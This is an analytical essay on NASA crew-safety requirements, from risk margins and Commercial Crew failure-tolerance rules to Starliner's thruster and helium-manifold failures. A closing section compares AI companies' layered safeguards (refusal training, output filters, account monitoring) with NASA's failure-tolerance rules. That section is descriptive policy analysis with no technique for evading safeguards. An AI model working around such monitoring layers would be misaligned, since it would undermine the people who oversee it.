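The paper recommends adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system. For a design that uses familiar technology and faces little schedule pressure, the added margin should be about equal to the known risk. For a vehicle developed under conditions like the Shuttle's, it should be about four times the known risk, and under extreme pressure, up to nine times. Designers could drop the margin after at least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system if there was evidence that the risk had leveled off.

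If the Shuttle's margin applied to Altair, the total risk would be five times the calculated figure, so 1 in 206 would become about 1 in 41. To meet the target of 1 in 250 with that margin, engineers would have needed a calculated LOC of 1 in 1,250. That margin may be too harsh for Altair, because the pessimistic guess for landing already covered some of the uncertainty. But 1 in 41 is close to NASA's more recent threshold for lunar operations on the first two Artemis landings, which Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports as about 1 in 40.

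Defenders of early PRA often argue that designers need it mainly to compare options. Mattenberger and colleagues expected comparisons between designs to be more useful than the estimate of total risk. If every risk estimate is too low by the same factor, the ranking is still correct and engineers will add mass in the right places.

However, the errors in the Shuttle's risk estimates were not spread evenly across hazards. A margin can correct a total that is too low without showing engineers which hazard they missed. A model that underestimated ascent debris, for example, would have given designers little reason to add mass to protect the wing, where debris damage led to the loss of *Columbia*.

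## The Commercial Crew requirements, 2010 to 2017

In February 2010 the White House backed a plan for NASA to buy rides to the Space Station from private companies. NASA's human-rating rules were mandatory only for vehicles that NASA developed, so they did not automatically cover these rides. Another rule required NASA to analyze the risk before putting its people aboard a vehicle it did not control. In December NASA published certification requirements for the companies, based on the human-rating rules. SpaceRef's *Commercial Crew Transportation System Certification Requirements for NASA Low Earth Orbit Missions* (2010) reproduces the opening pages.

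NASA avoided calling this certification "human-rating". The term would have implied that NASA approved the vehicles for carrying anyone, when it was certifying only flights with astronauts it employed or sponsored. A NASA spokesperson quoted in *'Human-rating' document hits the Web with new name* (Clark, 2010) gave another reason, which was that people might think a human-rated vehicle was safe to fly to the Moon or Mars, although the certification covered one specific mission.

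### Buying rides instead of spacecraft

NASA had directed the design of Apollo and the Shuttle and could order changes to them. It now planned to certify and buy a service, which it called a significant departure from its past approach. The companies' vehicles ranged from capsules to Sierra Nevada's winged Dream Chaser, so a rule that specified four identical computers or a particular kind of escape rocket would have suited some designs and excluded others. Companies could choose their own equipment under rules about results, such as surviving a failure or keeping the risk below a limit.

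Some companies also wanted to use existing rockets. NASA agreed to consider a rocket's flight history when judging whether it met the intent of a requirement, though it could still insist on modifications.

NASA already bought satellite launches, but companies had built those rockets mostly to Air Force and Defense Department standards, which did not cover carrying people. NASA therefore had to supply crew safety requirements without designing the vehicles itself. It told companies that it wanted to give them "maximum flexibility" and, at their request, explained the reason for each requirement. A company that understood the reason could propose another way to achieve the same result.

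The contracts gave companies another reason to want clear requirements. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts worth up to $6.8 billion combined. Under a fixed-price contract, a company that underestimates the work needed to meet a requirement normally pays for the extra work itself. NASA had revised its requirements in November 2013, partly so that companies could make more accurate proposals.

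NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (CCT-REQ-1130, 2017) divides technical standards into three groups. Companies had to follow some exactly, including those for encryption and for contaminants in the cabin air. For most, including those for parachutes, explosive devices, software engineering and structural safety margins, companies only had to "meet the intent" and could propose a different standard for NASA to approve. The rest were purely for reference.

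### From 39 pages to 295

The December 2010 text was 39 pages long. A year later NASA issued the first version of CCT-REQ-1130, which turned the general requirements into detailed ones for flights to the Station. Revision F, of September 2017, has 295 pages. Much of the added text explains the requirements and describes how to verify each one.

The Italian AstronautiNEWS article *Rilasciati i requisiti per la certificazione dei Commercial Crew Transportation* reproduces the 2010 safety requirements. Their rule on failures is almost word for word the one in Revision B, the 2008 human-rating rule. The table compares the 2010 failure rule and the main risk limits with Revision F.

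| Subject | December 2010 | Revision F (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in general | One, two or more, depending on analysis | One or more, depending on analysis |
| Guidance and flight-path control during the return to Earth | No separate rule | Two failures, or one with a dissimilar backup |
| Emergency equipment | Does not count toward failure tolerance | Does not count, and neither do aborts on the pad or during ascent |
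| Stowed spares | No separate rule | Do not count |
| Loss of crew (LOC), whole mission | 1 in 270 | 1 in 200, without help from Station inspections |
| LOC, ascent and entry | 1 in 1,000 for each | 1 in 500 for the two combined |
| Loss of mission | 1 in 55 | 1 in 55 |

The main addition is the separate rule for the return to Earth. NASA had moved away from a fixed requirement for two-failure tolerance over the previous decade, but this rule restored one for a few systems, with an alternative for designers who used a different kind of backup.

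### What counts as surviving a failure

The failure-tolerance requirements in Section 3.2.3 of Revision F start with the general rule from 2008. The system must tolerate at least one failure, and the company must use analysis to decide whether it needs to tolerate more. The rule again covers the whole system, so the backup can be in the rocket, the spacecraft, the software or the ground operations.

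The stricter rule applies to the systems that provide guidance, navigation and control of the flight path during the deorbit burn (which slows the capsule enough for it to fall into the atmosphere), entry and landing. These systems must tolerate two failures, or tolerate one and have a backup of a different design.

NASA's explanation of the clause gives no reason for singling out the return. One likely reason is that the crew has fewer alternatives then. During ascent, an abort system can pull the capsule away from a failing rocket, and at the Station the crew can wait aboard for another vehicle. Once the burn has committed the capsule to entry, the crew can do neither. By then the equipment may also have spent up to 210 days docked and mostly idle, all of it exposed to the same heat, cold and radiation. A backup of a different design gives some protection if those conditions have damaged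 the first system.

Parachutes and aerodynamic control surfaces are exempt from the stricter rule but must still tolerate at least one failure. A set of three parachutes that can land the capsule safely on two, like Apollo's, would meet that minimum.

As in the human-rating rules, primary structure, pressure vessel walls and pressurized lines are exempt from the failure-tolerance requirement if the company controls their hazards through design for minimum risk. But structural safety margins were among the standards for which companies could propose alternatives. NASA might therefore have been relying on a company's own standard for a part with no backup, and its review of that standard provided some of the protection that a backup would otherwise have provided.

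Aborts and other emergency systems again count in estimates of the probability of losing the crew, but not toward failure tolerance. If a rocket failed on 1 flight in 100 and the abort system saved the crew in 95% of those failures, rocket failures would lead to the loss of the crew on 1 flight in 2,000. That is a quarter of the risk allowed for ascent and entry. The rocket would still have to tolerate at least one failure without using the abort system.

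The list of emergency systems resolves the human-rating standard's ambiguity about pressure suits by classing them only as emergency equipment. But it also includes unguided ballistic entry, the Soyuz backup that the standard gives as an example of dissimilar redundancy. A company therefore could not count ballistic entry toward failure tolerance and would need a better dissimilar backup for guidance.

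A company also cannot count equipment that the crew would have to install. In NASA's example, two spare electronics boxes stored aboard a spacecraft that already tolerates one failure do not make it three-failure tolerant, because nobody has connected them. The rule suits a vehicle that flies alone for only about a day on the way up and 4 to 8 hours on the way back, since the crew would have little time for repairs.

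The provision on common-cause failures is the weakest because it uses "should" where the others use "shall". NASA wanted companies to separate or protect redundant systems, including their wiring, tanks and power supplies, so that one unexpected event would be unlikely to disable both. In CCT-REQ-1130, "shall" marks a binding requirement that the company must verify, and "should" marks good practice that the design has to address. A company therefore had to prove that it had enough backups, but the separation that makes those backups useful was only a guideline. The risk estimate was supposed to account for shared causes, but it could include only those the analysts recognized.

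NASA could grant an exception to a company that could not provide the minimum failure tolerance. The text gives three conditions:

- The analysis can state, with enough confidence, how much risk the missing failure tolerance adds.
- NASA judges the risk acceptable.
- The company controls the hazard through a process with standards and margins that make up for the missing failure tolerance.

An "or" joins the three conditions, so on a literal reading meeting any one would be enough. A company could then qualify by calculating the extra risk accurately, even if the risk was large. NASA probably meant the first two conditions to apply together, with the third as an alternative, and it kept the final decision either way.

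### One deorbit system under three rules

A hypothetical capsule shows how much the rules differ. It has left the Station and cannot go back. It has two identical strings of thrusters, each with its own propellant, valves, power and controller, and either string can complete the deorbit burn. If both fail, the crew is stranded in orbit.

This design does not comply with the 2005 rule, because two failures would kill the crew. The designers could add a third string or request an exception.

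The 2008 rule could allow this design, which tolerates one failure, if the designers justified stopping there with an analysis. If each string fails on 1 mission in 100 and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, as in the earlier beta-factor example, adding a third copy lowers the risk only from about 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000. The designers could reasonably argue that the third copy's mass would be more useful elsewhere.

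That argument does not satisfy the Commercial Crew rule, because the thrusters control the flight path during the deorbit burn and the second string is a copy of the first. NASA did apply this kind of rule to propulsion. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists a lack of required two-fault tolerance for deorbit burns among the problems with Boeing's capsule. The designers could add a third identical string, replace the second with a different design, or ask for an exception.

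| Design | 2005 rule | 2008 rule | Commercial Crew rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical strings | Needs an exception | Allowed if analysis supports it | Needs an exception |
| Two strings of different designs | Needs an exception | Allowed if analysis supports it | Allowed |
| Three identical strings | Allowed | Allowed if analysis supports it | Allowed |

The Commercial Crew rule accepts the last two designs, and their risks can be similar. If the second string is a cruder system that fails 1 time in 10, independently of the first, both strings fail on 1 mission in 1,000, about the same as with three copies. If the different string is as reliable as the original, both fail on only 1 mission in 10,000. The 2005 rule would have allowed the three copies but required an exception for this design, which is ten times safer.

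That advantage disappears if the two designs share something important. If both take propellant from the same tanks, and the tanks fail on 1 mission in 1,000, the crew is stranded on about 1 mission in 910. The clause does not specify how different the two designs must be, so NASA's reviewers would have to look for anything important they share.

Meeting the failure-tolerance rule might not be enough either. A deorbit system that fails on 1 mission in 1,000 would use a fifth of the allowance for the whole mission. If other parts of the capsule had already used most of that allowance, the designers would need a better deorbit system than the rule required.

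### Close to the Station

A failure while a capsule is approaching or docking can endanger everyone aboard the Station as well as the capsule's crew. NASA therefore applied a different document, SSP 50808, which sets the technical conditions for commercial vehicles that visit the Station. The 2010 text required companies to follow its section on failure tolerance near the Station and while docked. In Revision F, SSP 50808 took precedence over CCT-REQ-1130 during operations with the Station, and companies could not propose an alternative to it.

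Revision F's failure-tolerance section does not state how many failures SSP 50808 requires a vehicle to survive. The number was probably two, as in the Station program's own rule. If so, a capsule near the Station had to survive two failures, rather than the "one or more" of the general rule.

A thruster that sticks open shows the difference. Far from the Station, the capsule might drift off course while the crew closed a second valve, but they would have time to correct it. During the last few meters of the approach, the same thruster could push the capsule into the Station. Under a two-failure rule, the designers would have to prevent the collision even if the second valve also failed. Using a different design for the second valve would not be enough by itself, although the Commercial Crew rule for the return to Earth accepts that substitute. The same thrusters could therefore need more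 failure tolerance when approaching the Station than when returning to Earth.

### The limits on risk

The failure rules set a minimum, and two limits on the risk of loss of crew (LOC) helped determine where a company needed to exceed it. Revision F requires this risk to average no more than 1 in 200 for a mission and 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined.

Analysts do not know the true risk, so they calculate a range of possible values and give each a probability. "Average" here means the mean of those values, weighted by probability. If analysts thought there was a three-in-four chance that the risk was 1 in 400 and a one-in-four chance that it was 1 in 80, the mean would be 1 in 200. The capsule would only just pass, even though its most likely risk was half the limit. Using the mean makes a company account for the possibility that its vehicle is much riskier than it expects.

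A capsule that used its whole allowance of 2 in 1,000 for ascent and entry would have 3 in 1,000, or about 1 in 333, left for the rest of the mission. That is 60% of the 5 in 1,000 total, but it has to cover up to 210 days in orbit, which is about 1 in 70,000 per day if spread evenly.

NASA wanted ascent and entry to be about ten times safer than on the Shuttle. The Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, one during ascent and one during entry, so a limit of 1 in 500 on the combined risk of losing a crew in those phases is about seven times better than its record.

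NASA was inconsistent about how to divide the allowed risk of losing the crew. In 2010 it gave ascent and entry 1 in 1,000 each, which adds up to 1 in 500. Boing Boing's *requirements to be a space tax* (2011) quotes an interview in which Ed Mango, the manager of the Commercial Crew Program, gave 1 in 500 for each. A vehicle at both of Mango's limits would lose its crew during ascent or entry on about 1 mission in 250, which is a higher risk than the 1 in 270 he gave as the limit for the whole mission.

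Mango's reason for separate limits was clearer. NASA did not want a company to use a very safe ascent to justify less protection during entry. The combined limit in Revision F allows this exchange. For example, a company could meet it with a risk of 1 in 2,000 during ascent and 1 in 667 during entry. The rule on failures during the return may have made this less of a concern, since a capsule must have the required backups for entry however safe its rocket is.

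The limit on loss of mission, 1 in 55, is much looser. AstronautiNEWS says that an early return counts as a lost mission and that the corresponding figure for Orion and its rocket is 1 in 200. Over ten flights, the chance of losing at least one mission is about 17% at the 1 in 55 limit, and the chance of losing a crew is about 5% at the LOC limit of 1 in 200.

### Why 1 in 270 became 1 in 200

The figure of 1 in 270 came from Constellation, according to Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel minutes quoted in *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (Bergin, 2015). Constellation began with a goal of 1 in 1,000, which came from a 2005 study and matched what the Astronaut Office had asked for. That was roughly ten times better than the Shuttle at the end of its program. When engineers examined the hazards in detail, especially micrometeoroids and orbital debris, they found the goal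 impossible to meet and settled on 1 in 270. NASA gave the commercial companies the same figure "to keep an even playing field".

Debris then made 1 in 270 seem unattainable too. For the Shuttle's last flight to the Hubble Space Telescope, in 2009, engineers put the risk of losing the vehicle and crew from debris damage to the heat protection at 1 in 185, which is more than Revision F allows for all causes together. Hubble's orbit had more debris than the Station's, and the Shuttle was a bigger target than a capsule. But a capsule would stay in orbit for months, while the Shuttle's flight lasted less than two weeks.

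Extra computers or thrusters do little to reduce this hazard. A capsule has one heat shield, and a hole in it may not matter until the capsule reenters. Designers can add shielding, but that makes the capsule heavier. NASA can also reduce the risk after launch by inspecting the capsule, choosing a less exposed docking port or shortening the stay. If an inspection finds serious damage, the crew can wait at the Station for another vehicle.

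In March 2015 NASA changed the limit to separate the protection provided by the spacecraft's design from that provided by operational controls. The revision record in NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) describes the new value as a measure of the design's robustness against debris. The companies had to reach 1 in 200 without relying on the Station's inspections or other operational controls, and NASA committed to closing the gap to 1 in 270. According to the minutes, there was "still a 1 in 270 requirement", with part of it assigned to the companies and part to NASA.

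To close that gap, NASA had to remove about 26% of the risk from a capsule that only just met the limit. If ascent and entry used their full allowance and all the improvement came from the time in orbit, the risk in orbit would have to fall by about 43%. The Panel warned that some of the methods carried their own risks, such as the dangers of a spacewalk to inspect a heat shield. It still thought NASA was proceeding in an orderly and well-considered way.

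The change relaxed the requirement for the companies. With the ascent and entry allowance held at 1 in 500, the old limit allowed a risk of about 1 in 587 for the rest of the mission, and the new one allowed 1 in 333, about three-quarters more. Astronauts would be no worse off if NASA's inspections and other measures worked as planned. But part of their protection now depended on what people did during each mission, which no test of the capsule could confirm in advance.

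### What advisers and auditors found

In May 2017 the Panel found that Boeing and SpaceX were making good progress but had not yet met the LOC requirement. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports the requirement in the companies' contracts as a single figure, 1 in 270, although NASA had divided it two years earlier. NASASpaceflight's *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* (2017) quotes the minutes, which describe both companies' figures as "somewhat worse than those targets". Orbital debris was the main contributor to the estimated risk, and NASA was considering design changes and ways to reduce the risk during operations.

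In November 2017 Lisa Colloredo, the program's deputy manager, told a committee of the NASA Advisory Council that the companies were making good progress. According to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*, the agency expected them to meet the 1 in 270 requirement or come close to it. A capsule that only came close would still miss the limit, and NASA would have to decide whether to accept the extra risk.

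NASA had a numerical limit for the risk of loss of crew, but in 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA had no consistent way to assess that risk. The level of risk NASA was accepting therefore depended on which part of the organization presented the results. Federal rules on internal controls call for managers to define the risk they will tolerate in clear and measurable terms.

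The 2015 change meant that the same capsule could have a risk of 1 in 200 without inspections and 1 in 270 with them, so a manager who heard only one figure would need to know whether it included inspections. Assumptions about debris could shift the result further.

Flight experience would take a long time to settle such disagreements. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 200 would require about 600 missions without a loss, which would take 150 years if each company flew one mission every six months.

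## Flight experience and new standards since 2018

The American capsules Orion (NASA), Crew Dragon (SpaceX) and Starliner (Boeing) all follow rules that start from one-failure tolerance. Crew Dragon has carried astronauts to the Station regularly since 2020. Starliner has carried astronauts there once, in June 2024, and returned without them. Investigators later found that Starliner's design had not met a failure-tolerance requirement for years before anyone noticed.

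### Orion's two classes of exception

By 2019 Orion's designers had settled on what *Trends in Human Spaceflight* calls "universal single-failure tolerance", except for hardware with zero failure tolerance and hardware that relied on design for minimum risk. Single-failure tolerance was a minimum, and Orion's avionics and some other systems tolerated two failures.

The two classes probably separate different kinds of hazard. Margin and testing can make up for the lack of a second tank wall, but extra thickness won't keep a valve from sticking. Listing a valve with no backup as zero-failure tolerant makes it harder for a program to claim that the valve is as well protected as the tank wall.

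Each exception needed the agreement of the program's Technical Authorities and a separate safety and engineering review panel. The 2019 review compared the safety criteria for Apollo, the Shuttle and Orion with records of problems on the ground and in flight. Its engineers accepted that no program could fully meet requirements that keep changing. They looked most closely at propulsion hardware in the two exception classes, asking how mature the technology was, where failures clustered and whether the overall risk had changed. They did not want future programs to treat their findings as universal rules, and they warned that fixing past failures would not guarantee future success.

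### Starliner's gap in the return to Earth

Starliner has a crew capsule and a service module, whose thrusters slow the spacecraft so it can leave orbit. Its propulsion system had problems before the first crewed flight. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that ten thrusters failed on the first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, after a timing error caused excessive firing. In August 2021, a countdown test found 13 of 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut, and the program had to replace the service module. Three more thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight, in May 2022.

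In March 2024 managers at NASA and Boeing thought these problems had been solved. According to The Space Review's *Star-crossed liner*, NASA's Commercial Crew manager, Steve Stich, said they had done everything they could to avoid missing anything. In May a faulty valve on the rocket postponed the launch, and engineers then found a small helium leak at one of Starliner's thrusters. Helium flows through shared pipes called manifolds and pushes the propellant to the thrusters. When the engineers traced which thrusters depended on which manifolds, they discovered that two failures could leave the crew stuck in orbit.

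Starliner's service module has four compartments, called doghouses, spaced 90 degrees apart. Each holds both large maneuvering thrusters and smaller ones for fine control. The Commercial Crew rule required the burn to leave orbit to survive two failures, or one if there was a backup of a different design (dissimilar redundancy). Starliner could perform this burn with several combinations of the two thruster types, but both types shared their helium supply, so they were not separate backups. If helium failures disabled two neighboring doghouses, none of the planned combinations would work.

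Stich called it "a pretty diabolical case", and Boeing's program manager, Mark Nappi, estimated that it arose in less than 1% of the possible combinations of failures. That is a share of combinations, not a probability. The four doghouses form a ring, so four of the six possible pairs are neighbors. If an event disabled two whole doghouses and every pair was equally likely, the crew would have a two-in-three chance of losing the planned ways of leaving orbit. The 1% figure is reassuring only if such an event is very unlikely.

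NASA and Boeing devised another return procedure that split the maneuver into two burns using four of the small thrusters. They also decided to fly with the helium leak. Tests had found no leaks at the other thrusters, and according to SpaceNews, Stich was confident that "we don't have a common-cause failure mode".

Seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds leaked during the flight. The investigators' most probable explanation, as reproduced by SpaceQ, was that the seal material was incompatible with the oxidizer and the seals' O-rings fitted poorly. The flight controllers managed the leaks, so the manifolds had not failed completely. But if each doghouse has two manifolds, all four doghouses had at least one leak. The oxidizer was nitrogen tetroxide, which also attacked the O-ring in Skylab 3's leaking pipe connector in 1973.

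### Five thrusters near the Station

Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on June 5, 2024. As they approached the Station the next day, two of the small rear-facing thrusters failed. R&D World reports that they would have lost full control, meaning the ability to move in every direction and turn about every axis, after one more failure. Flight rules required an abort at that point. A third and then a fourth thruster failed, and the spacecraft could no longer move forward.

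Five thrusters shut off in all. Ground controllers recovered four of them, and the crew docked. The thrusters probably shut off because oxidizer turned to vapor, which reduced its flow, and because Teflon valve parts bulged and partly blocked that flow. Frequent firing commands made both problems worse.

The thrusters had met a two-failure rule, since the crew still had full control after two failures. The rule did not help with the next three failures, which had the same causes as the first two. In a hypothetical capsule with 20 thrusters, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing during a flight, five or more would fail on only about 1 flight in 730,000. So when five fail on one approach, the assumption of independence is almost certainly wrong.

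An abort would have depended on the same propulsion system. An early return can count toward failure tolerance, but it is a weak backup when it relies on the failing systems. The alternative way home devised in May also relied on the small thrusters, and five of them shut off less than two weeks later.

NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. It landed safely in September after 93 days in space, instead of the planned 8 to 14. During the descent, one of the capsule's own thrusters failed to fire, which left that thruster system with zero failure tolerance. The system had apparently started with tolerance for one failure, which would satisfy the Commercial Crew rule only if the capsule also had a backup of a different design. Investigators suspect that the thruster was corroded by an acid that forms when leftover propellant meets carbon dioxide. Other thrusters on the capsule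 may have had the same exposure.

### How NASA had judged the design

The requirement for the deorbit burn was explicit, and the flaw had existed since early in development. New Space Economy reports that reviewers inspected complicated schematics by hand instead of using automated tools, which would explain how repeated reviews missed the problem. It also reports that, once the flaw was found, the program accepted a variance to fly with tolerance for one failure. This account is second-hand.

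A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of failures, so a system with 100 valves, pipes and thrusters in total has 4,950. Reviewers can check what happens if each part fails, but they are unlikely to work through thousands of pairs by hand. The Shuttle program needed a costly audit to find such combinations in its avionics.

The thrusters' qualification tests never reproduced the conditions that made several thrusters fail together in flight. According to New Space Economy, engineers tested thrusters separately and cooled them between runs to save time. In flight, a thruster could also heat up from sunlight, its own repeated firing and the larger engines beside it. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman, who took office in December 2025, acknowledged that Starliner's propulsion system had operated outside its qualification limits.

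The two uncrewed flights had given some warning. New Space Economy reports that the spacecraft recorded thruster pressure too rarely to capture very short firings, and that engineers mistook real damage for faulty sensors. Isaacman criticized the earlier investigations for often stopping at the immediate cause or accepting a failure as unexplained. Without knowing why three thrusters had failed in 2022, nobody could say whether the failures were independent.

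NASA also knew less about this spacecraft than it had about the Shuttle. In a letter to employees, Isaacman wrote that a "limited-touch" approach to the contract had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify Starliner confidently. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report by the agency's internal auditors, attributes part of the problem to overconfidence based on Boeing's long experience in spaceflight and its use of some components that had flown before. NASA had limited rights to Boeing's flight-simulator training data but did not use those rights, so it never fully analyzed the failures in simulations.

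The Commercial Crew rules set a fixed failure count in only a few places, including the return to Earth, and reviewers still missed Starliner's violation there. Starliner's history therefore does not show that NASA should have kept a fixed count instead of relying on risk analysis. A fixed count is easier to state, but both methods depend on reviewers who know how the spacecraft is put together, and NASA had given up some of that knowledge by buying a service.

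NASA had also arranged another kind of backup by hiring two companies, so that one could carry astronauts if the other's vehicle was grounded. This backup worked in 2024, when Wilmore and Williams stayed on the Station and later returned in a Crew Dragon. But NASA concluded that its determination to keep two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Some witnesses told investigators that managers believed the program could succeed only if Starliner launched.

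### What NASA changed after the flight

At first, NASA did not declare the flight a mishap, and the Commercial Crew Program investigated itself. The agency appointed an independent team in February 2025 and released the team's findings a year later. The Space Review notes heavy redactions in the sections on the technical causes of the leaks and thruster failures.

On February 19, 2026, the day of the release, NASA classified Starliner's flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that the category covers direct costs of at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed craft, or certain unexpected departures from controlled flight. Starliner's cost was about 100 times the threshold. *Challenger* and *Columbia* were also Type A mishaps, but Isaacman said he was not comparing the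 flight with those disasters. The inspector general's office blamed ambiguous reporting rules for some of the 21 months NASA took to classify the flight.

The investigators made 61 recommendations. Some concern hardware, including the thrusters, the helium seals and failure tolerance for deorbit burns. Others cover testing, data collection, hazard analysis and how NASA and Boeing make decisions. NASA will not put another crew aboard until engineers understand and correct the technical causes, fully qualify the propulsion system and carry out the appropriate recommendations. Isaacman also promised leadership changes and wants NASA to rely less on outside engineers.

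Meeting these conditions has been slow. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) quotes the inspector general's audit, which found that the helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March 2026. In June, Kent Rominger of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said NASA was still deciding what it would accept for the next uncrewed flight (Spaceflight Now, 2026).

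NASA and Boeing gave a new schedule in September. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the uncrewed cargo flight, Starliner-1, should launch in January 2027. Astronauts will not fly until 2028 because further safety redesigns could take months or years, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026). ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026) reports that NASA is also putting more staff support and money into the repairs.

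### Crew Dragon's record and the 1 in 200 limit

SpaceX's Crew Dragon has done much better. NASA OIG reports that the capsule and its Falcon 9 rocket earned certification in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by the end of June 2026. None of them lost a crew. That record would be unsurprising if the risk of losing a crew were 1 in 200 per mission, or even many times higher.

| True risk of losing the crew | Chance of 12 missions without a loss |
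|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 94% |
| 1 in 50 | 78% |
| 1 in 20 | 54% |
| 1 in 10 | 28% |
| 1 in 5 | 7% |

At 95% confidence, 12 missions without a loss rule out only a risk worse than about 1 in 4.5 per mission. Adding Crew Dragon's private flights would not lower that limit much, since even 24 flights without a loss would rule out only a risk worse than about 1 in 8.5.

A tally of lost crews would also count Starliner's crewed test as a flight without a loss, but partial failures are more informative. Starliner had thruster failures on all three of its flights, which was strong evidence of a shared problem long before anyone could have estimated the capsule's risk from lost crews. A few flights can therefore expose a serious weakness in one system if engineers find out why each part failed, but they cannot show that a capsule meets a risk limit of 1 in 200.

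### The current standard

NASA's current failure-tolerance rule is in NASA-STD-8719.29, the technical standard for human-rating that the agency approved in December 2023, six months before Starliner's crewed flight. NASA moved the requirements there unchanged from NPR 8705.2C, a procedure that also covers certification, because its directives may no longer contain technical requirements. It planned to update the procedure afterward. The agency's experts proposed many changes to the draft standard, but NASA deferred them to a later revision, which is supposed to reflect its plans for the Moon and Mars and its work with commercial partners.

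Starliner illustrates the standard's warning that redundancy alone does not meet the intent of the rule. Its identical thrusters gave little protection against heat that the tests had not reproduced. Using different thrusters also helped less than it seemed to, because they shared helium manifolds. The standard also calls it "highly desirable" for performance to degrade predictably, so that people have time to detect a failure and recover. Starliner's thrusters dropped out one after another during the approach to the Station, when the crew had little time to respond.

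The accompanying probability requirement sets a safety threshold, which is the highest risk NASA will tolerate for a particular mission, and a safety goal, which is a long-term target for missions that fly repeatedly. The threshold for lunar operations on the first two Artemis landings is about 1 in 40, five times the risk that Commercial Crew allows for a whole mission to the Station.

NASA must also specify how certain analysts need to be that a design meets these levels. A certainty requirement can be stricter than the Commercial Crew limit on average risk. If analysts think there is a 75% chance that a capsule's risk is 1 in 400 and a 25% chance that it is 1 in 80, the capsule just meets an average limit of 1 in 200. It would fail a requirement of 80% certainty that the risk is no higher than 1 in 200, because the analysts are only 75% certain.

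A program also has to list its largest risks and justify any fast-moving phase of flight in which the crew has no dissimilar backup or abort. It must support its estimates with ground and flight test data. On Starliner, meeting this last requirement more fully might have drawn attention to the thrusters, because the ground tests were unrepresentative and the flight data had gaps.

For hazards such as radiation, orbital debris and structural failure, the Technical Authorities can accept approved standards and margins without a separate waiver for every cause. That should prevent a list of exceptions as long as the one for the Shuttle's avionics, but it also gives people fewer occasions to ask whether an exception is still justified. However, *Challenger* flew with a waiver for its booster joint, so requiring one doesn't ensure that anyone will reconsider the risk.

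By the standard's definition, a spacecraft obtains human-rating certification before its first crewed flight. Commercial Crew has its own certification and treated a crewed flight as the last major test before granting it. Wilmore and Williams were therefore helping to test whether Starliner met NASA's requirements while depending on it to get them home.

### Whether detailed rules are returning

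NASA's 2008 revision cut back detailed requirements and left more to analysis, but the agency has since added detail elsewhere. The 2023 standard allows Technical Authorities to impose further requirements on particular systems, and if a general requirement conflicts with one written for a specific technical field, the specific one takes precedence.

NASA's propulsion standard, JSC-67723, is the clearest example. Revision A appeared in June 2026, four months after the Starliner findings, but work on the standard began earlier, since this is a revision. The standard does not allow programs to rely on design for minimum risk when a valve might stick shut, so they must provide another way to perform the valve's function or seek an exception.

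The 2024 avionics guide by Hodson and colleagues addresses whether two units can fail separately, a question that Starliner's reviewers missed. Its method is for electronics but applies easily to propulsion. Engineers would treat everything that depends on one helium manifold as a single region, because one failure could disable all of it. They would then remove each pair of regions in turn and check whether the remaining thrusters could bring the crew home. Eight manifolds give only 28 pairs to check, compared with thousands among individual parts. This check would have quickly revealed the problem with the neighboring doghouses.

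Deep-space missions leave less room for such an oversight. Wilmore and Williams could wait at the Station for about nine months until another company's capsule brought them back. A crew on the way to the Moon would have no station nearby and perhaps no second vehicle. HEOMD-003 Revision B, Bayt's 2024 requirements for these missions, therefore calls for the spacecraft to keep its crew alive without help from Earth.

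The new detail mostly concerns what designers may count as a backup and how they must support that claim. NASA has not restored the requirement for two-failure tolerance everywhere. The added detail partly addresses the engineer's 2008 complaint that the revised rule was not clear and verifiable, because a reviewer can check whether two thrusters share a manifold more easily than whether a risk model is sound. But Starliner's deorbit requirement was already clear, and its schematics already showed the shared manifolds.

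## What AI safety policies require of layered safeguards

Companies that build advanced AI systems often protect against the same harm in several ways. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon might first face a model trained to refuse, then a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and then a monitoring system that flags the account. Each measure is a safeguard layer, and engineers call this approach defense in depth. A regulator or a company could require a set number of layers, much as NASA requires a spacecraft to survive at least one failure.

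Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's current safety policy requires a set number of safeguard layers. The main legal duties in the European Union and three American states concern how companies manage risk, what they publish and who audits them. For now, counting layers is a proposal, or a way of arguing that a model is safe.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) is the proposal that comes closest to specifying a number of layers. It advises developers and policymakers to ensure that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", a principle taken from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Taken literally, this means at least two layers against each harm, which is close to NASA's minimum. The principle by itself sets no standard for how good either layer must be.

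### From required safeguards to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was closer to a checklist than its later versions. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced many of the specific controls with descriptions of the result they had to achieve, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

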